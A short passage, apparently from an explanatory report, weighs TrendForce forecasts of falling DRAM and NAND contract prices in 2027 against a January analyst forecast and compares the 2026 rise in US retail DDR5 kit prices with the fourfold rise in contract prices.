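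If TrendForce is right about DRAM, Ubrani's January forecast will hold, since prices would begin to fall just after late 2027. He could still be partly wrong about NAND flash. Three quarterly falls of 5% would leave NAND prices 14% lower by the third quarter of 2027, though people could disagree about whether that is "substantial". According to GeekRadar, TrendForce also sees room for prices of older types of phone memory to start falling sooner than expected in 2027 as phone makers cut production.

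Retail prices may not follow contract prices closely. In late November a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit averaged about $675 in the United States and was still getting more expensive, according to *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026). That is about $21 a gigabyte, compared with about $14 for the high-end 64-gigabyte kits of early January. The comparison is rough because the kits differ in size, but the retail increase of around 50% is far smaller than the fourfold rise in contract prices since late 2025. Much of the shortage's effect had already reached retail prices by January, before it reached most large buyers' contracts.
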